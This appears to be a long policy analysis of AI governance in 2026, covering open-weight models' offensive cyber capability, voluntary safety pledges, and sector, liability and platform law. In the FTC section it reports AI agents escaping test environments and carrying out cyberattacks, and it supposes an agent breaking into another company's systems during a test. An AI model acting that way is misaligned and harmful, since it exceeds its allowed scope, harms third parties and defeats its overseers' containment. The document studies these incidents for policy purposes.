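By December, the hacking ability of open-weight models had risen sharply. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did.

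Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already completed. The test networks again had no human defenders. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi ran as released and refused nothing.

A successful run with Kimi cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 per success.

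The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyber exploits. That would make sense if the American models refused to write attacks, since a distiller would have had no such answers to collect. But Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved organisations could use. Moonshot may have developed the skill itself, or the skill may have come from general coding ability, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview. In either case, Moonshot could still have distilled coding and reasoning from the models on public sale.

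Others measure the gap in time, by how long ago the best closed models reached the best open-weight model's current score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports such a comparison for cybersecurity from the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index and counts only publicly available models.

| Source | Date | Capability | Best open-weight model | Lag |
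|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general, US models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Some of the differences come from the method. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. On cyber tasks, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 148 days, or about five months, after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and thinks the gap has broadly held since July.

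### Whether buying time is worthwhile

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that denying rivals access to AI cannot keep the United States ahead. They observe that the US lead over China narrowed during three years of chip controls, and think the controls may have accelerated this by pushing China to build cheap, open alternatives. On OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and promised access without borders.

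The measurements support their claim that a lead does not last. The evidence that controls shortened it is weaker. Distillation and better algorithms would have helped Chinese developers even without the controls, and nobody can observe how large the gap would be in that case. OpenRouter's figures show what its customers choose, which depends on price as well as capability.

AISI accepts that closed models' capabilities will spread and treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Whether that is enough for a particular flaw depends on a simple sum:

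time to spare = lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

If the lag is five months, and it takes one month to find a flaw, two to fix it and one for users to install the fix, users are protected with a month to spare. If the fix takes four months instead of two, attackers have the capability a month before users are protected.

Repairs have been slow so far. By early November, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had disclosed, although maintainers had received some of the reports only recently. Installation also matters, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000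 each.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027. Until then, defenders can also take measures that do not depend on finding every flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Organisations can fix these without access to a frontier model.

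Open-weight models help defenders too. During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

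If hospitals are that slow, a five-month delay is valuable to them, provided the people who protect them can work during it. The June order shut Anthropic's defensive partners out of Mythos 5 for two weeks, about a tenth of the time before Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model.

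## Voluntary industry pledges

Moonshot chose to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, just as it had chosen what to train and how to test it. Export law rarely affects these choices because it applies when something moves, such as a chip or a file. Since 2023, several governments have tried to influence such choices by asking companies for voluntary pledges.

In theory, a pledge works as follows. A company publicly promises to do something, for example to let outside experts attack a model before release. Researchers, journalists and rivals compare its conduct with the promise. If the company falls short, it loses reputation or customers, or lawmakers lose patience and impose a rule. A company that cared only about money would keep a promise as long as

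cost of keeping it < chance that outsiders notice a breach × penalty for the breach

If the promised testing costs $10 million and outsiders would notice its absence one time in five, the penalty for skipping it has to exceed $50 million to give the company a financial reason to do it. Companies have other motives for keeping a pledge, including the convictions of their founders and staff. But nobody sets the penalty for breaking a pledge in advance, and the company controls much of what outsiders can see.

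A pledge can cover internal tests, the security of weights, employees' use of unreleased models and the decision to release, without anyone first having to settle whether a model counts as "technology". Outsiders know little about some of these practices. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, found that of nine leading companies, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company for a period.

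### The White House, Seoul and Paris

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about dangers with governments and one another
- protect unreleased weights
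- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can do
- research risks to society
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulation covered the same issues. The Trump administration later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the pledges.

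At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty companies went further and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By November 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signers, had not published one.

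The frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which a developer must respond in a stated way if its model reaches a stated capability. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

President Macron of France hosted the third round, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Stanciuc's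 *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Moonshot, which had released Kimi K3.1 Pro five days earlier, is on neither list.

Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that considers its existing practices adequate can therefore sign without changing anything.

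The promise to build mechanisms for shutting a model down is firmer, and it extends to training and internal use. But the signers did not agree on when they would use those mechanisms, although companies had promised in Seoul to stop under certain conditions. The Paris declaration sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that safeguards will be removed from open-weight models.

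The French and Dutch governments' official copies list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the official Canadian copy does not.

### How companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signers. They used only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

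The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. Companies scored lowest on weight security, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of them scored zero. However, a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Some of the eleven also did little model development and had few weights to protect.

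Some of the high scores are misleading too. The commitment to mark AI-generated media averaged 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no images or sound got full marks. The average among the eight that did was 84 per cent. The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done that anyway to sell their products.

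The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, grades companies against absolute standards rather than only their own promises. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, and Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Mistral came last and had no published safety framework, yet it signed the Paris Call five months later, so a signature alone is weak evidence of what a company does.

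Companies can also change the promises outsiders are trying to check. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive safety frameworks from seven developers, covering 710 commitments. Of the meaningful changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added, and it counts minor and major changes equally.

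Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision:

silent share = (unannounced changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

In revisions that came with any account of the changes, companies did not say what had changed in 252 of 392 cases, or 64 per cent. In 134 of these, the company named the commitment or its general type but did not describe the change. The other 118, or 30 per cent of all the changes, were not announced at all. Counting both groups, companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a research-capability threshold by effects such as doubling the rate of progress. It removed the number in a revision that it announced as having "sharpened" its capability levels.

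Claude models did much of the coding for the study, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models agreed well on whether a promise had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had properly announced the change. The 75 per cent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 per cent figure.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. The wording was often too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had done it. Even a precise pledge cannot be checked by outsiders if the company keeps the evidence to itself. The White House commitments include examples of both problems.

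| Promise | Who could check it | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | any reader | all 16 companies did |
| Share information with governments | the governments concerned | public evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Detect insiders who might steal weights | an auditor with access to the company | public evidence for Anthropic |
| Protect children | nobody, until someone defines it | credit for any constructive step |

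Meta got credit under the last promise for working with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A more precise promise could specify the product, the protection and the deadline for introducing it.

An independent inspector needs to check promises about secret work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. An outside auditor could confirm that a company has a programme against insider theft without publishing how it works. Wang and colleagues also suggest that each signer publish a report six months after making a pledge, saying what it did and whether it would have done the same without the pledge. The Paris Call doesn't require this of individual signers, though its participants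 agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

### A promise kept and a promise withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of its kind. It set out "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one before. Anthropic promised to apply the next level's safeguards if a model became capable enough to need them, and to pause if they were not ready.

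In May 2025 the company kept the first part by activating ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. The safeguards include classifiers that block material useful for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that it has applied such safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The incentives favoured keeping this promise. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail, so its staff knew what to build, and it could build the safeguards on its own. It could then keep selling its models, and it describes the operational burden as reasonable. Breaking the promise would have embarrassed a company known for its safety policy. Anthropic is the main source for this account, but outsiders can see some of the result because users notice when a classifier blocks their requests.

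The pause was a much bigger commitment. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy without it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". By December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier, so a leading company that paused for longer could fall behind models anyone can download.

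Anthropic also gave other reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models appear before they finish. Anthropic also said that some of the security it wanted at higher levels was beyond any single company, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strictest standard for protecting model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national-security community.

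The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report this as one of the company's justifications for changing the policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. A company that decides for itself whether a condition has been met can avoid acting on a promise by leaving the question open.

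Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would pause. The second version of its policy had added a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. They conclude that it is better for Anthropic to admit the limits of its commitment than to leave in place a promise it would not honour.

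Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two measures. Every three to six months it will publish a risk report, which will cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress. These measures make it easier to see what the company is doing, but they do not require it to stop if it reports that the risk is too high.

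Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it never had to choose between pausing and openly breaking its pledge. A company can rewrite a pledge on its own, whereas changing a contract usually requires the other party's consent. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, in some cases citing what competitors might do.

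A company would lose less by pausing under a joint promise, because its rivals would stop too. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But they would stop only if other well-funded developers, including those in China, did the same under verifiable terms. They have not settled what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so supporting one does not yet require them to give anything up.

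### Acting before there is a law

Supporters of pledges can fairly reply that legislation takes years and companies can act in the meantime. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and by early 2026 twelve companies had one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on those frameworks when they wrote rules requiring developers to publish their own. A legislature starting in 2023 would have had little practical experience to work from. It was also useful to learn about Anthropic's trouble with the biology thresholds before anyone wrote them into law.

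A legal duty to publish a framework does not determine what the framework must promise. If a company weakens its framework, an auditor who works from the latest version will treat the weaker promise as the standard. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its framework, but it did not for version 3.0.

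Lawmakers may mistake a pledge for a solution and put off writing a rule. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. But it is hard to know whether lawmakers would have acted sooner without the pledges. Anthropic blames slow federal action on a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth.

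Governments can also weaken companies' incentive to cooperate. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, in line with the administration's voluntary approach. The June order followed despite that review. Officials may need to act on new evidence even when a company has cooperated, but companies have less to gain from volunteering for review if they can lose a product as suddenly as those that refuse.

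## Sector regulation, product liability and platform law

Companies cannot rewrite the rules for medical devices or bank loans as they can their own pledges. Most sector, product liability and platform laws are older than today's AI. They apply to a use, such as diagnosing cancer, to a product that injures someone, or to an intermediary that carries other people's content. A regulator applying one of these laws only has to show that someone used, sold or hosted something it covers, without working out how capable a model is in general.

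In the Hoover Institution paper *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) thinks rules on the use of AI are workable and notes that they are already spreading. He is much more doubtful about regulating the development of more capable systems, because no country can limit what the rest of the world builds. But some capabilities aren't tied to a particular use. Finding software flaws is useful in every sector and has no regulator of its own, whereas reading mammograms is a defined task with a regulator and a large clinical trial.

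### Reading mammograms

Software sold for finding breast cancer in X-ray images is a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from the product's intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it, and can demand evidence that it works for that use before it goes on sale. In the EU, the maker usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. Makers must also report serious incidents after the sale, and regulators can order a recall.

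The task is narrow enough to test properly. Gommers and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, and calculated

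sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening with AI found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5 per cent), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8 per cent) without it. False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

Most of the gain comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Some of those may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, so a fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that women benefit. Interval cancers fell by 12 per cent, but chance could explain a difference of that size. A regulator still has a known error rate and a comparison with current practice.

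Device regulators can also accommodate software that improves after approval. The FDA lets a maker submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. This works well for retraining software on more mammograms, because the task and the test stay the same.

It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. A patient who uploads a scan and asks what it shows is using the chatbot for diagnosis, but its provider may never have offered it for that. In that case, the FDA will generally have no application or trial to review, and it cannot see the conversation. Such cases may reach a court first. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led the pastor to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary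 embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

### Finding software flaws

A flaw in a widely used program can affect hospitals, banks and power stations at once. The FDA can require the maker of a hospital pump to deal with a flaw in the pump's software, but it has no authority over the AI model that found the flaw.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the closest thing to a general law on software flaws, covering hardware and software from baby monitors to computer programs. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities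 in digital products*, 2026).

These duties apply to the manufacturer of the flawed product, not to the developer of the model that found the flaw. They begin only when someone exploits the flaw, so a manufacturer that receives an AI-written report of an unexploited flaw does not have to notify anyone yet. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to fix flaws without delay while they support a product. Volunteers who write open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but companies that build the volunteers' code into their products are not. All the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November 2026 were in open-source projects, so the person best placed to write a fix will often have no legal duty to do so.

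Hacking law applies to the person who exploits a flaw. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled on software agents that visit websites for their users. According to the technology blog Techdirt, the court decided that a person, rather than an agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute. It is difficult to decide which person that is. The statute generally requires intent, and an engineer who tells an agent to complete a test may not have intended it to break into another company's computers to do so.

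A ban on a use works better when the use has no lawful version. On 1 August 2026 Minnesota banned apps and websites that let people make sexualised images of someone without their consent, with fines of up to $500,000. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that the developer xAI tried and failed to block the law. Legislators could ban this use outright because nobody has a good reason for it, whereas a similar ban on reports of software flaws would block reports that maintainers need.

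### What a bank supervisor can demand

Bank supervisors can see more than most regulators because they send examiners into banks, read confidential files, and can make a bank show how it tested a model before relying on it. American lenders must also give rejected applicants the specific reasons, so a bank that uses AI in lending needs to be able to explain its decisions. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to report major technology incidents, test their defences and keep a register of their technology suppliers. European supervisors can also oversee suppliers they consider critical to the financial system, including large cloud companies.

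A bank that uses a developer's model through an API can show its supervisor the prompts, the outputs and any documents the developer supplied. It usually cannot show the weights, the training data or the results of the developer's private tests. The developer may also replace the model, and the bank's own tests then apply to a model it no longer uses. The bank can guard against this with a contract that fixes the model version for a time, and a supervisor can require one.

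A bank supervisor's authority is weakest when someone outside the banks it supervises uses the AI system. It can forbid a bank to use a system, but it cannot stop a thief from using the same system to look for flaws in the bank's software. It can still require the bank to install fixes quickly and practise responding to attacks. These measures help whichever system the thief uses, though they will not prevent every attack.

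### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices but does not license AI or approve products. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes deception as a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

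The FTC has used the deception rule against exaggerated claims for AI products. In comments filed with the agency, Sayyed (2026) cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, and the FTC alleged that the true figure on general text was 53 per cent. A claim like that is easy to judge because someone can run the detector and count its mistakes.

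In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened a broader inquiry into AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) links the inquiry to growing concern about safety, including concern over incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders had signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House the day before.

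On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. The FTC can therefore obtain internal records about unreleased models, which a medical regulator or bank supervisor would rarely see.

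The FTC will find it harder to build a case from those records. Suppose an agent in an internal test breaks into another company's systems. The developer's advertising did not mislead that company, which may not even be a consumer. The FTC could argue that the developer promised the public careful testing but did not do it, or that poor containment exposed ordinary people's data. It has long treated weak data security as unfair, but usually when a company failed to protect its own customers. It has not publicly accused either developer of breaking the law in this inquiry.

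The deception rule can also give a voluntary pledge some legal force. When a company falsely tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive if it mattered to those customers. A company that promises nothing runs less risk, so the rule gives companies a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague unless customers insist on precise ones.

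The FTC also has limited power over a chatbot's answers. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that an executive order had told the agency to address developers who alter outputs to comply with state law. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the proposal's legal analysis covers companies' claims about their models but not the models' outputs. Arnold & Porter expect developers to object that "accuracy" is hard to define for a system that must also consider safety. For example, a safeguard may need to withhold an accurate explanation of how to exploit a flaw.

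On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was presenting its share offering to investors. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), an agency spokesperson says that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but gives no details. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The timing supports that claim, though OpenAI had also received a subpoena. Anthropic also said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. The FTC would probably obtain such changes through a settlement, which would bind only the company that signed it.

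### When software is a product

European law now treats AI systems as products for some purposes, which weakens the claim that an AI capability is not a good. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the liability rules date from 1985 and were revised in 2024. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

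The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A model can therefore be a product even if its weights never leave the provider's servers. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

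A court judging whether a product is defective must also consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise while it still controls the product, including defects caused by an update or by the lack of a needed security update. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it put the product on the market.

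Suppose a faulty update makes mammography software overlook a type of tumour it used to find, and a woman's treatment starts a year late. She could claim compensation from the manufacturer, but she would have to show that the software was less safe than the public was entitled to expect. A single missed tumour would be weaker evidence of a defect than a failure to detect that whole type, because screening with AI in the Swedish trial still missed about one cancer in five.

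Wrong advice is harder to classify because the directive does not count information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021, under the old rules, that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful health advice. A reader had followed a tip about grated horseradish, left it on too long and injured a foot. If a chatbot gives the same advice, its provider can argue that this too is only information, and the user can reply that the software is at fault because it repeatedly produces bad advice. The user's argument seems stronger if the user can show a pattern of such advice, but no ruling under the new directive has settled the question.

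The directive helps much less when someone uses AI to attack a hospital. The hospital cannot claim, because only natural persons can receive compensation. A patient injured when the attack disabled a machine could sue the machine's maker if the machine's security was defective, even though a criminal caused part of the damage. To sue the AI developer, the patient would have to identify the model and show that it was defective because it helped the attacker. That would be very hard if the attacker ran an open-weight model on private machines. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some publishers of weights would not be liable under it.

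### Chatbots and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American internet companies a strong defence when users post something harmful. The Congressional Research Service explains that it prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. But under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it. If a chatbot writes a false accusation in reply to a neutral question, it is hard to name a provider other than the chatbot's operator.

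An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the immunity almost certainly does not cover AI-generated content, but noted that no court had settled the matter. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 courts had mostly decided chatbot cases on other grounds. People who sue AI companies usually allege defective design or negligence, and these claims do not depend on who published the words.

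In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known example, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the companies might have owed users a duty of care because the risks were foreseeable. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. According to Brittain (2025), she held that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

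AI companies can also win lawsuits without Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over false statements ChatGPT made about him. Quinn Emanuel reports that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because its warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and it had worked hard to reduce such errors. The ruling gives developers a reason to warn users and improve their models. It may give less protection to a provider that advertises its chatbot as a reliable source on law or medicine.

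Some cases fall between hosting content and writing it. In *Bouck*, a court accepted that a social media platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that other courts do not have to follow the decision, and that the court was assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Courts also disagree about recommendation systems, which select users' posts without writing anything. In 2024, a federal appeals court allowed claims against TikTok over its recommendations, but in 2025 a New York appeals court held that Section 230 protected Meta's.

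There is a case for giving AI developers some immunity. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the legal scholar Jess Miers finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately bypasses them. Eric Goldman, another law professor, suggests that courts might treat the model and the user as something like co-creators. On this view, a user who spends hours breaking a model's safeguards to obtain attack code should carry more of the blame than one who receives it after an innocent request. A court can consider the user's conduct under ordinary negligence law, but the developer would first have to go through a lawsuit that complete immunity would have ended early.

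Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises an August 2026 decision that Meta could not immediately appeal a refusal of Section 230 immunity. A company refused immunity may now have to fight the whole case before an appeals court considers its defence, even if that defence is good. This could be expensive for a small AI company, whether or not it wins.

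### Whether the Digital Services Act reaches chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT's search function, which the Commission designated in August 2026. The Act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", so a written summary can count as a search result. The additional duties apply to OpenAI four months after notification, at about the end of 2026. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

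Platform law can also apply to a chatbot when it is part of a platform. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. X is a very large platform, so it had to assess the risks of adding Grok and letting the images spread. If a software company used the same model through an API to search for software flaws, the platform rules would not apply, even if the model's capabilities were identical.

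A provider can have the legal duties of a search engine but lack a host's protection from liability for text its own AI generates. Techdirt reports that in 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The software had confused the publishers with other companies and connected them to scams. None of the linked pages made that connection, so the court treated the claims as Google's own content and held it directly liable. The ruling was a temporary injunction from one regional court, but its reasoning would apply to many chatbots.

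The EU may soon regulate chatbots directly. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes a proposed KIDS Act whose age restrictions and safe-design requirements would cover both platforms and AI chatbots. Officials could apply such a law to a chatbot without first deciding whether it was a search engine.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines rules for particular uses with rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The EU later changed some of the Act's deadlines through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main dates are now as follows.

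| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

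Medical device law already requires evidence that mammography software works, and from August 2028 the AI Act will add requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Similar requirements will apply to a bank's credit-scoring system from December 2027.

Finding software flaws is not on the list of high-risk uses, but the rules for general-purpose models can cover it. Developers of these models must keep technical documents and give companies that build on the models the information they need. This should ease some of the bank's difficulty in finding out about a model it rents. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

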